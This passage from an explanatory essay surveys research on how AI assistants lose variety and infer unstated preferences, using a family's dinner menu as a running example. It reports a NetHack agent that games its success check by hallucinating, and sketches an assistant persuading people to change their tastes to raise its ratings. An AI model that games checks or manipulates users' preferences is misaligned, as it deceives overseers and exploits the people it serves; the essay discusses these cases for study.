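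Parikh found a similar pattern with single words. In a larger Olmo model, the share of answers matching the most common answer of the 105 models went from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning, then 58% and 57% after the later stages. The base model had already ranked that common answer first among the likely candidates in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning didn't raise this figure, but it made the model more likely to act on its ranking. (Parikh sampled the base model without instructions, so part of the jump came from learning to answer at all.)

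The base model never produced the word "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but it made up 14% of answers after fine-tuning and only 2% at the end. The word occurs in just 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and in some of them a random-word tool returns it. These examples may have taught the model to favor the word, though Parikh points out that the evidence is only a correlation.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested the role of fine-tuning by training a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The model's answers still converged on particular images for four of the five. The researchers then added one example for each topic and trained the model again. When the example used the model's most common image for that topic, the image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the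 sixth most common, that image reached only 1–12%. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and 48% of answers about time still used a river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify sameness but can't introduce it. Their results support only a weaker conclusion, because the model learned an implausible image for time after fine-tuning on five to seven copies of the example. Real fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples, and a popular answer may appear many times.

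The base models produced varied images when simply asked to complete a sentence. When the text began with a cheerful offer of help, as an assistant's reply might, Llama gave the river 87% of the time and Olmo gave the thief 85%. A base model can still produce the varied answers, but writing like an assistant makes them rare.

In these open models, most of the loss of variety appears at supervised fine-tuning, and the base model largely determines which answer becomes most common. Preference training can still greatly reduce variety if it goes far enough. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a Llama model that had already been through these stages and trained it further against a reward model. In one test, the average number of different answers it gave to the same request fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For models whose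 intermediate versions are kept private, the loss may be anywhere between these results and the 4-point loss in Olmo's Think version.

### Asking the model for something different

The easiest remedy is to reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five usually increased the measured variety. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the labelling model failed to classify more of the answers. The researchers did not check whether the metaphors were still good.

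Parikh found that models asked for something unusual tend to give the same few answers. The 44 models tested named 4 different fruits when asked for any fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual one. But durian made up 44% of the answers to the second request, and the three most common fruits made up 84%. A person who asks for an unusual dinner every Friday might get the same three dinners in rotation.

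Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. Their evidence is that switching off a model's written reasoning failed to restore variety on nearly every task. This doesn't show that rewording would fail too, but the results with fruit and poets are compatible with their conclusion, since rewording spread the answers out without removing the favourites.

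### Rewarding quality and variety together

Developers can also put variety into the reward. Li and colleagues call their method Darling. For each request the model writes eight answers, and a classifier trained on human judgements decides which of them say essentially the same thing. An answer's variety is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Training then uses

reward = quality × variety.

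If seven of the eight metaphors are rivers and one is a weaver, each river differs from one of the seven others and gets a reward of 2.0 × 1/7, or about 0.29. The weaver differs from all seven and gets 1.5. Training therefore makes weavers more common until the two rewards are equal on average. If the model gives the river with probability p and the weaver otherwise, a river differs from another random answer with probability 1 − p, and a weaver differs with probability p. The average rewards are equal when 2.0 × (1 − p) = 1.5 × p, so p is about 57%.

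*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gets the same proportion with a different method. Its method divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, which leads the model to give answers in proportion to their rewards. Here the ratio is 2.0 to 1.5, or 57% rivers.

Both calculations depend on where zero lies on the scale, which comparisons between answers can't determine. Adding 10 to both scores wouldn't change any prediction about the raters, but it would move the balance to 51%. If the scores were negative, multiplying by variety would penalize the more unusual answer. A developer who uses either method has to set the zero point first.

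Darling worked well in tests. The results below compare it with training on quality alone. Quality is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test with an AI judge, and variety is the average number of different answers to one request:

| Model | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Trained on quality alone | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Trained with Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before | 44.6% | 2.95 |
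| Trained on quality alone | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Trained with Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Rewarding variety did not reduce quality here. Li and colleagues think the reward made the model explore more during training and so find better answers. They also tested a method that trains on the most varied good answer and against the least varied poor one. In the smaller model, this method kept variety at 4.34 but reached a quality of only 43.5%.

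The classifier is a similarity measure and has the usual difficulties of such measures. Before training with Darling, the larger model answered Amazon all four times it was asked for one shop that sells leather wallets. After training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but a shopper looking for a new shop would call the second one a repeat.

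Varying the answers to separate requests also doesn't guarantee a varied month of dinners. Suppose an assistant trained in this way chooses each night between lasagne, rated 9, and curry, rated 8. It would choose at random, serving lasagne 53% of the time, and would repeat the previous night's dish on about half of all evenings. The family would get both dishes in good proportion but would still complain about the repetition. To avoid that, the reward also has to cover the order of the dinners.

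### Judging a whole sequence

A developer could ask raters to compare menus instead of single dinners. Suppose one menu is lasagne, lasagne, curry, curry, and the other is lasagne, curry, lasagne, curry. If each back-to-back repeat lowers the family's score by 4 points, the first menu scores 26 and the second 34, and almost everyone will choose the second.

The standard method assumes that a sequence's score is the sum of separate scores for its steps, so it can't learn a preference for alternating dishes even when raters see whole menus. Both menus here contain two lasagnes and two curries, but only one alternates them. If each dish has a fixed score, the two totals are equal, and the method predicts an even split however often raters choose the alternating menu. A developer can therefore test whether raters consistently prefer one ordering of the same dishes. If they do, the reward model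 needs a memory of earlier dishes.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) built reward models of this kind. They treated each sequence as a collection of steps with one overall label and unknown individual rewards. A network reads the steps in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, so the reward for tonight's curry can depend on previous meals. In several simulated tasks, the method accurately recovered known reward functions, and agents trained with the learned reward models performed well.

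People give less reliable comparisons than a known reward function does. A family comparing two menus on paper is choosing in advance, and Read and Loewenstein's snack experiments showed that people who choose in advance tend to ask for more variety than they want when it is time to eat. Raters could follow each menu in full before judging it, but comparing two month-long menus would take two months.

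In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question whether people compare sums of reward. They propose that people judge a stretch of behaviour by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

Suppose a rater compares two single evenings. In the first, the family had curry last night and the assistant serves lasagne, for a reward of 9. In the second, the family had lasagne last night and the assistant serves curry, for a reward of 8. A model based on summed rewards predicts that the rater will prefer the first evening. But both choices follow the best plan, which is to alternate the dishes, so both have zero regret. Serving lasagne twice in a row earns 5 on the second night, while alternating averages 8.5 a night, so the repeat has a regret of 3.5.

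Knox and colleagues prove that a program can recover a reward function equivalent to the true one from unlimited comparisons of this kind. They also prove that in several settings this is impossible under the model based on sums. The regret model also predicted real people's choices better.

Using regret does not make the reward function take earlier meals into account, however. If the function scores each dish separately, the best plan is lasagne every night, and any curry has a regret of 1. The method also assumes that raters know roughly what the best plan would be, which is easier to know for two dishes than for a year of school lunches.

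### Showing people what the system inferred

All these methods infer why somebody made a choice, although the person could often just say why. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, developed a way to ask. They use a language model to turn each option's text into 4,096 numbers, and give each number a weight in the Bradley–Terry formula. Twenty choices aren't enough to determine that many weights, so their program asks a language model why somebody might choose each option, and condenses the reasons into about ten qualities, such as a film's emotional depth or the intensity of its action. It then estimates only how much each person cares about those qualities.

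In two experiments, about 900 people each made 20 choices between films or between ways of handling a moral dilemma. The ten qualities predicted their other choices better than ten random combinations of the numbers did, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas.

Some participants also saw, after each choice, what the program would conclude from it. One group could accept or remove each statement. Another could change it on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". Over and above the gain from the ten qualities, these corrections had the following effects on accuracy:

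| Correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The loss of 0.7 points was not statistically significant. People in every group preferred the corrected summary of their tastes, even in the group where corrections did not improve accuracy. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that a summary is right, although it may be a good reason to offer corrections. The corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices.

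For a dislike of repetition, the list of qualities matters more than being able to edit the statements. The qualities in these experiments describe each film on its own, without comparing it to what the person watched last. Somebody who picks a drama after a week of comedies could delete the statement that they love emotional depth, but couldn't replace it with "I wanted a change". A designer could add a quality such as "different from the last three", but the program would then need a record of those three films.

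### Learning from follow-up messages

People also correct an assistant without being asked, for example by telling it to shorten an answer, show the missing steps or suggest something else. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these follow-up messages to adapt a model to one person without retraining it or storing a description of their tastes.

While a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. UPSHIFT records these numbers for the first reply in a conversation, h₀, and for a reply after the user has asked for changes, h₁. The difference, h₁ − h₀, reflects how the user's requests changed the reply. UPSHIFT averages these differences over many conversations to get a direction v, then adds a small multiple of v to the model's internal numbers when the user asks something new. Corrections specific to one conversation should mostly cancel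 out in the average, leaving the changes the user asks for repeatedly.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users, which a language model played using public LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with the assistant. Another model then judged answers on new topics from each user's point of view, and the researchers ranked the versions with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The best version raised the rating of the smaller of two assistants from 1364 to 1605 and that of the larger from 1342 to 1592. A lead of about 240 points corresponds to winning four comparisons in five.

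Much of that gain may come from changes that most of the simulated users wanted, such as more detail or less padding, rather than from fitting the individual user. For five of the users, the researchers also tried directions learned from other users, and these did only about 32 to 105 points worse than the user's own. No real people took part, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice the difference.

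A single direction also suits a constant preference, such as one for shorter answers, better than a family's dislike of repetition, where the right adjustment depends on last night's dinner. If the family asks for curry instead of lasagne on Monday and lasagne instead of curry on Tuesday, the two differences point in nearly opposite directions and largely cancel when averaged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can cancel conflicting signals, and that one direction has little capacity for preferences that depend on circumstances.

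The same messages would be more useful if they were dated. Each one records what the family had just eaten, what the assistant offered and what the family wanted instead, the information a satiation formula needs to estimate how quickly they tire of a dish.

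## Relying on a language model's knowledge of unstated wishes

Language models learn from text in which people often write about food, boredom and what they would rather be doing. A family could ask an assistant built on such a model to plan a month of dinners, add "we'd like some variety", and leave the details to the assistant. The family could probably leave out the request for variety too, since hardly any published menu repeats the same dish every night for a month.

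A short instruction like this can replace the many numbers that the hand-written reward needed: a similarity for each pair of dishes, a recovery rate for each person and a weight for the whole term. A language model can guess from ordinary usage that spinach lasagne is nearly the same dish as lasagne, that few people mind rice twice in a week, and that pizza on Fridays is fine if the family calls it a tradition.

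Asking a language model for "some variety" gives the designer less control than setting a numeric weight on variety. A weight of 4 means the same thing every time the program runs, and the designer can plan the same month with weights of 2 and 8 and compare the menus. The model's interpretation of "some variety" may change with the rest of the request or with the next version of the model.

### What developers write down

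Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, including to produce artificial examples and to rank responses. Anthropic is therefore using a written description for part of the work that human raters do when they rank responses to train a reward model.

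In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith list several things Claude should pay attention to in a request. One is what the person is asking for, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. Another is the purpose behind the request. A person who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices.

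The list also includes "background desiderata", which Askell and Carlsmith define as implicit standards and preferences that a response should meet. They add that such a preference may be "not something the user might mention if asked to articulate their final goals". Their example is a programmer who wants the code to stay in the same language. The dislike of repetition also fits the definition. Asked about its goals for dinner, the family would probably mention health, cost and time, but forget to say that it doesn't want the same meal every night.

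Askell and Carlsmith also warn that Claude should not make too many assumptions about what someone "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But they count asking more questions than necessary during simple tasks as a fault too. An assistant that plans dinners has to work within both limits, because a family might prefer repeated meals to answering a questionnaire every evening.

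The constitution mostly explains aims for Claude to apply, instead of laying down rules. Askell and Carlsmith argue that rules often fail in situations nobody anticipated, and that training on a narrow rule can have broad side effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. They concede that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. The rule "never repeat a dish within a week" has the same advantages and faults, since anyone can check a menu against it but it would forbid the leftovers.

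OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, contains hard rules that users can't override, along with defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes these defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Only an explicit instruction can override some defaults, such as truthfulness, while hints can override others, such as tone. The April 2025 version of the *Model Spec* counts context, background knowledge and the user's history as hints. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. If "suggest the family's favourite" were a default that hints could override, a log showing lasagne on the last three nights would be enough.

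The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes misunderstood tasks among the risks it covers, giving the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants agents to weigh such side effects, partly by considering whether an action is reversible. Serving a third lasagne is reversible in the sense that the family can eat something else tomorrow, so an assistant can safely guess about dinner more often than about files.

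Developers could try giving a capable model a short goal, such as "be helpful and safe", and letting it work out the rest. OpenAI accepts that this can work in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively. It once had to tell its models to show their working on hard calculations, but they now learn to do so in training. But OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, and that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation. Both points apply to choosing dinner. Even a very intelligent assistant can't work out that the family ate curry at a friend's house last night without being told or having some evidence.

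### A language model as the judge of what is new

A designer can also use a language model inside another system's objective, such as Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress. That reward has trouble with tasks that are easy to learn but pointless. An agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can make progress at collecting three, then four, and so on, though a person would consider these different tasks repetitive.

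Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to make this decision in *OMNI*. They worked partly in Crafter, a simple survival game, and added trivial variations of this kind to its list of tasks. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the model predicts which of the others people would find interestingly new. Training then concentrates on tasks that the model predicts are interesting and that the agent can learn at its present level. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

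Here the language model serves as a measure of similarity that nobody had to specify. It also receives a record of what the agent has already mastered, which it needs to judge novelty. The agent has little opportunity to exploit the model's judgements because it can't invent its own tasks. That protection is weaker in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a later version by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, in which a language model writes new environments as computer code. The program compares each new environment with the most similar ones in its archive and discards it if another call to a model rates it uninteresting. Language models tend to give the same few answers when asked for something unusual, so the environments and the judgements about them may reflect the same narrow idea of what is new.

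In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) turned a language model's preferences into a reward for an agent playing NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that describes events in short messages. The model, Llama 2, read pairs of these messages and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as for human raters, and then trained the agent to earn that reward. The agent reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The researchers could also reword the instructions to Llama 2 to produce agents that preferred collecting gold, going deeper or fighting monsters.

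Llama 2 compared single messages without knowing what had happened earlier in the game, so its preferences couldn't express a dislike of repetition. Klissarov and colleagues had to add one by hand. They divided the reward for a message by a power of N, the number of times the message had appeared in the current game:

reward = r / N^β.

Suppose a message is worth 1 the first time it appears. With β = 1, ten appearances earn 2.9 in total, and the total keeps growing, though more and more slowly. With β = 3, the total never exceeds about 1.2. This discount removes most of the gain from repeating one event, but it has two familiar weaknesses. The count never falls during a game, so a message's value doesn't recover after a break the way a family's liking for lasagne does. Also, two messages that describe the same event in different words have separate counts.

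In one task, the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. It learned instead to make itself hallucinate, which changes how monsters look in NetHack, and to wait until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The program that checked the result counted this as success. The hack appeared when the researchers combined the reward from Llama 2 with the task reward, but not when they used either alone. They called this misalignment by composition. The loophole was in the hand-written check, not the language model's judgement, but the example shows that adding a sensible reward to another can help an agent find a loophole.

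These results suggest that the model in the family's assistant should be shown the recent log along with each proposed dinner, so that it can judge whether people who ate lasagne on Monday and Tuesday are likely to want it on Wednesday.

### How well models meet unstated requirements

The evidence so far concerns games. Several research groups tested in 2026 whether assistants act on what people leave unsaid, and found a consistent gap between how assistants handle stated and unstated needs.

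*MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) draws on anonymised records from a real map service. In one example, someone who has just arrived by train looks up a hospital and asks how to get there. Driving directions would answer the question, but the person has no car. The paper uses what people did after each request to reconstruct what they had wanted, then keeps only the needs that an assistant could have inferred beforehand from the conversation, the user's profile, or the time and place.

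This produced 500 cases. The table shows the scores of five of the 12 models, out of 1, without extended reasoning:

| Model | Stated needs | Unstated needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.915 | 0.717 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.909 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.927 | 0.674 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.830 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.608 | 0.364 |

Extended reasoning helped the three models tested with it, but did not close the gap. Part of the trouble was that all the models rarely looked in the user's profile for the information and tended to ask the user questions instead. Bai and colleagues point out that a request for directions obviously calls for the route planner, whereas a model opens the profile only if it realises that the request leaves something out.

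The scores are limited because GPT-5.3 simulated the user and judged the answers, and was also one of the models tested. The overall score, called the probability of acceptance, is the product of the two kinds of score for each case, and no real user accepted or rejected an answer. Still, this test is closer to ordinary life than most because the needs came from what real people did.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found a similar pattern in their simulated iPhone tasks. The best model fully passed 48.3% of the tasks but met 72.7% of the separate requirements on average, so many of its failures were partial. In one task, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one each, to listen to a podcast. Besides connecting the earphones, the assistant has to switch the sound to mono so that each person hears everything, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the setting changes.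 In the published run, the agent took all these steps.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that agents often acted without checking the context, such as the calendar. Agents also turned on a main feature but missed the settings it depended on, or made permanent changes that should have been temporary. The agents were not allowed to ask questions, so the test can't show whether a model would have noticed that it needed to.

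Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Extended reasoning added at most about 1.5 percentage points. These comparisons are imperfect because the researchers revised tasks until a model failed them, which lowers the scores of the models they used for the revisions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, tried to make an agent look for the information it needs. In their main example, someone asks "where is Lin Wei?" but wants to know whether she is free to talk. Before the agent answers, a language model estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need, as a number from 0 to 1. The program then limits how many things the agent may look up, allowing none if the gap is below 0.2 and more for larger gaps.

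They tested the method on 100 questions about characters in a simulated town, and a language model scored how far each answer met the unstated need:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer from what is visible | 0.223 |
| Look things up when it seems useful | 0.733 |
| Full AURA method | 0.804 |
| AURA's limit on lookups alone | 0.827 |

The last row shows results for a version without the language model's suggestions about what to look up. This version did better than the full method because the suggestions sometimes led the agent to a weaker source. The estimated gap also did not predict well how much looking things up would help, since questions with larger estimated gaps benefited less. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that the estimate is useful mainly for deciding whether to look anything up at all.

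Eight human raters were less impressed by the answers than the scores would suggest. They compared AURA, the full method, with the agent that looked things up when it seemed useful. They showed no significant preference for AURA on any measure and rated its factual accuracy lower. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long and included claims that its lookups didn't support. The experiments mostly used one small, older model as both agent and judge, so the exact scores matter less than the difference between covering a need and giving a good answer. For example, an assistant asked "what's for dinner?" could score well by analysing the last fortnight's menus, even if the user only wanted a suggestion.

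A simple rule, such as always checking the log before proposing a meal, might be enough for dinner. In an early test with 25 questions, an agent that always consulted the characters' private information scored 0.851, against 0.803 for AURA, though the test was too small to show which was better. A list of last week's dinners is usually harmless, but the same rule can violate privacy when the records are sensitive, as a calendar or medical record may be. In another test, an agent that consulted every source broke a privacy restriction on every question, while a version of AURA never did.

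### Preferences that emerge over months

A wish for variety is hard to detect from one conversation, because it may show only in remarks that the family makes weeks apart, none of which mentions variety. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such evidence. They invented 100 users with a total of 1,300 preferences and wrote conversations that revealed each preference in one of four ways. The most direct was a plain statement. The least direct spread the evidence over several conversations. For example, a person might be keen to try something and later report how it went, without ever saying outright that they dislike it.

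Models followed preferences less well when the evidence was less direct. They also did worse as more unrelated conversation surrounded the evidence, up to about 142,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Scores fell further when the unrelated conversation was placed between the evidence and the question. The decline was clearest in GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made little use of users' preferences in free-form answers, however directly users had expressed them.

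The same models scored much higher on multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues suspect that the models often found the right option because it differed from the other three. When the models had to judge one option at a time, their scores fell closer to chance. A designer who tests an assistant by asking it which of four menus the family would like may therefore overestimate how well it would write a menu itself.

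A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences improved the GPT-5 models' answers about as much as more elaborate methods did. With still longer histories, searching the record and giving the model the five most relevant exchanges worked better. Models had more trouble applying a preference to a new area, such as inferring from someone's choice of cruelty-free cosmetics that they would like eco-friendly cleaning products. An assistant could likewise learn that the family is tired of curry but fail to infer that they would also tire of hearing the same album at every meal.

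Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, show how much the handling of memory matters. Their system condenses each past conversation into a short list of numbers, links the lists relevant to the current request, and gives the model a numerical summary. With a small open model, it averaged 72.3% on four tests of stated and unstated preferences, compared with 61.1% for the best competing method and 30.5% for giving the model the whole history. Ke and colleagues trained the model on this kind of task, so the result doesn't show how much a leading model would gain from the same memory system.

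None of these tests measures the dislike of repetition directly. Guo and colleagues sort preferences into four types, which are liking something, disliking something, accepting only one thing, and preferring one thing to another. "I like lasagne, but not again this week" doesn't fit any of them, because it depends on what the person has eaten lately. Testing it would require a dated log of meals and a request whose best answer changes from day to day.

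The most recent models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since, so the results may not hold for current models. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, however, so newer models won't necessarily do better. The results suggest that models often know what people would want once they have the facts of a situation, but don't reliably look for those facts. A designer can partly correct this by giving the model the log and reminding it to look.

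### Understanding a wish and acting on it

In his 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already solved much of the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes roughly as people would, which Yudkowsky and his colleagues considered very hard. Barnett pointed out that anyone could now describe an everyday situation to GPT-4 and get a sensible judgement of it. He argued that people should become more optimistic because this part of the alignment problem had turned out to be easier than expected. He didn't claim that alignment as a whole was solved, or that GPT-4 would act on its judgements in every case.

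Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that he had misread the older argument. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent system to understand what people want. They thought the difficulty was getting it to care, meaning to adopt those wishes as its own aim, and that a model's correct answers to questions about values are little evidence of that. Bensinger had made the same point ten years earlier in the title of an essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. A later example is the superintelligence that eats cheesecake forever, which knows that people would be bored but doesn't care.

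The two sides disagree partly about what the earlier essays meant, which no experiment can decide. Barnett has a good case on the practical question. A designer in 2009 could refer to the human idea of sameness only by defining it, and Yudkowsky's example of the recoloured game level shows how hard that is. *OMNI* got a usable version of that idea by asking a language model. Developers now refer to "implicit standards" in a training document without listing them, which would be useless if models couldn't fill in most of them.

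The reply is also right that a system may not act on a correct judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Askell and Carlsmith put human oversight above Claude's own ethical judgement because they worry that attempts to give it good values may fail. The long-horizon tests are a mild example, because models that could pick out the right option often ignored the preference when writing freely. But a one-sentence reminder helped, so this looks more like failing to use the information than like pursuing a different goal. It is weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would aim to satisfy the preferences it recognises.

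Developers differ over how far a system should adopt people's values as its own. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it wants its models to follow instructions within set limits rather than pursue this goal autonomously. Anthropic wants Claude both to have good values and to accept correction. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a page on the forum LessWrong, called this plan "wildly optimistic about ambitious value learning", arguing that people can't treat a system's refusal to cooperate as a clear warning sign when its goals are complicated. Refusing to cook a third lasagne would be a fault in an assistant that only follows instructions, but if the assistant is supposed to care about the family's deeper interests, the refusal might be either a fault or what its makers intended.

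### Whether good judgement survives heavy optimisation

A language model that judges ordinary menus well may do badly when an assistant searches for the menu the model scores highest. Suppose the model judges menus correctly except for one in 100,000, which is worthless but gets a perfect score because of odd wording. An assistant that drafts ten menus at random and serves the best has about a 0.01% chance of drafting such a menu. If it drafts a million, the chance is about 99.995%. An assistant that drafts one will serve a worthless menu unless a good one also gets a perfect score. To keep the chance of drafting one at 1% for a million drafts, the model could misjudge only one menu in 100 million.

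A trained system learns from the scores instead of drafting at random, so it can move towards the judge's mistakes much faster than this calculation implies, as the NetHack agent did with the check for the Oracle. An everyday test of 500 cases would probably reveal none of these mistakes.

Human judges have the same weakness. Somebody who read a million menus would eventually be fooled by one, so even if Barnett is right that models judge about as well as people, maximising a model's score can still be unsafe. The assistant can reduce the risk by picking at random from the best 1% of its million drafts. Only about 10 of those 10,000 menus will be worthless, so the chance of serving one falls to about 0.1%. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which use the same idea.

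An instruction in words doesn't remove the problem if a system is capable enough to look for unusual ways to satisfy it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that language models are good at doing what people mean and that this helps, but he doubts it will be enough once systems are more capable and under more logical pressure. He compares the danger to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots reason their way from simple laws to running human affairs.

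Neither side has direct evidence about systems that powerful. The language model's ordinary judgement is probably good enough for an assistant that writes a few menus, has access to the log and lets the family change the plan. The case for relying on that judgement weakens as the system searches more widely for a high score and the family has less chance to object.

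## Choosing which version of the preference to serve

In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Stuart Armstrong writes that, thanks to "the miracle of boredom", he might prefer oranges if, and only if, he has been eating apples so far. He then considers a case in which he wants an apple today and will want an orange tomorrow, but wrongly believes that he will want another apple tomorrow.

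An assistant that asks him today and shops accordingly will buy the wrong fruit. Asking more carefully won't help, because he is answering honestly but is wrong about his future taste, as people often are. Armstrong therefore recommends assessing preferences over a period of time. But a longer period gives tastes more time to drift and the assistant more chances to influence them.

### Preferences about preferences

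A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how they should affect what happens. Armstrong's example is "I want to be able to follow my different tastes at different times." He can truthfully say this today without knowing what he will want tomorrow, and the assistant can buy both fruits and ask again in the morning. One reader commented that many people strongly want to follow their "illegible whims". An assistant can respect that wish by leaving choices open, but it can't use the wish to plan a month's shopping.

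Meta-preferences could also settle whether to count a habit such as the daily porridge as a preference. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong counts something as a bias only if the person would, at some level, call it one. The assistant can therefore discount the porridge if the person wishes they were less stuck in their ways.

But people's general principles can conflict with sensible choices. Many would agree that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third that they don't take. Yet someone who picks the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks this rule, because they would pick a different slice if the largest were gone. Armstrong's answer is to add another level of preference that endorses the polite choice over the rule. Boredom needs a similar exception. Otherwise, if someone says they want to be consistent about food, an assistant might treat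 their wish for curry after lasagne as a bias.

### Combining a person's preferences into one function

In 2019 Armstrong proposed a way to combine all of a person's preferences into a utility function, which gives every possible course of events a single score. The method starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their minds with everything else held fixed, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". Each has a weight for how strongly the person feels it. Armstrong defines preferences by these mental comparisons instead of by behaviour.

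The system finds partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weight each preference gets.

Suppose someone prefers lasagne to curry with a weight of 1, and prefers a change from last night's dinner with a weight of 4. After a lasagne, curry wins by 4 to 1. If they also feel that they shouldn't be fussy about food, and this meta-preference cuts the weight on change to 0.5, lasagne wins every night. The choice of dinner therefore depends on how much influence the system gives the meta-preference, which may have been a passing thought. Armstrong says a weakly held meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference, but someone still has to decide how much each counts against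 the other.

The function can depend on the past, so it can represent a dislike of repetition. Armstrong would also give slightly less weight to people's preferences about extreme situations in general, where their concepts may break down. That would slightly weaken people's verdict on Yudkowsky's endless replay.

He gave the plan at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI. He argued that it was worth trying because a capable system would predict that people reject the worst outcomes, so even a poor approximation should rule them out.

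*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* is sympathetic to the agenda but objects that it has too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition improved when researchers replaced such parts with larger models and more computing power, and the same may be true here. Much of the difficulty may lie in the first step, where the system must work out what someone had in mind when they made a comparison. The comments add that people are unreliable about meta-preferences and often state principles that would be disastrous if a system applied them.

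Language models have since made the first step look easier because they can often guess what people mean, but they don't settle how much a wish to be less fussy should count. Armstrong raises the further problem that people tend to reject values that someone else imposes on them. If a machine told people what they really preferred, many would reject the answer for that reason alone.

### Making people easier to please

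A system whose job is to prevent boredom can provide variety, or it can change people so that they no longer want it. Take the family's usual ratings of 9 for lasagne, 5 for a repeat and 8 for curry, and suppose they ate lasagne yesterday. Suppose also that five more evenings of lasagne, with remarks about the comforts of routine, would leave them content to eat it every night and rate it 9 each time. Over 100 evenings, the totals are:

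| Plan | By the family's taste each evening | By its original taste | By its new taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate curry and lasagne | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Persuade, then lasagne every night | 880 | 500 | 900 |

An assistant that maximises the ratings it receives will choose persuasion for any plan longer than 40 evenings. The family really does enjoy the later lasagnes, so the record is not false, as it would be in reward tampering.

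*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models such cases. The model has the usual state s and a second variable, θ, which represents everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both s and θ, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each θ has its own reward function R_θ.

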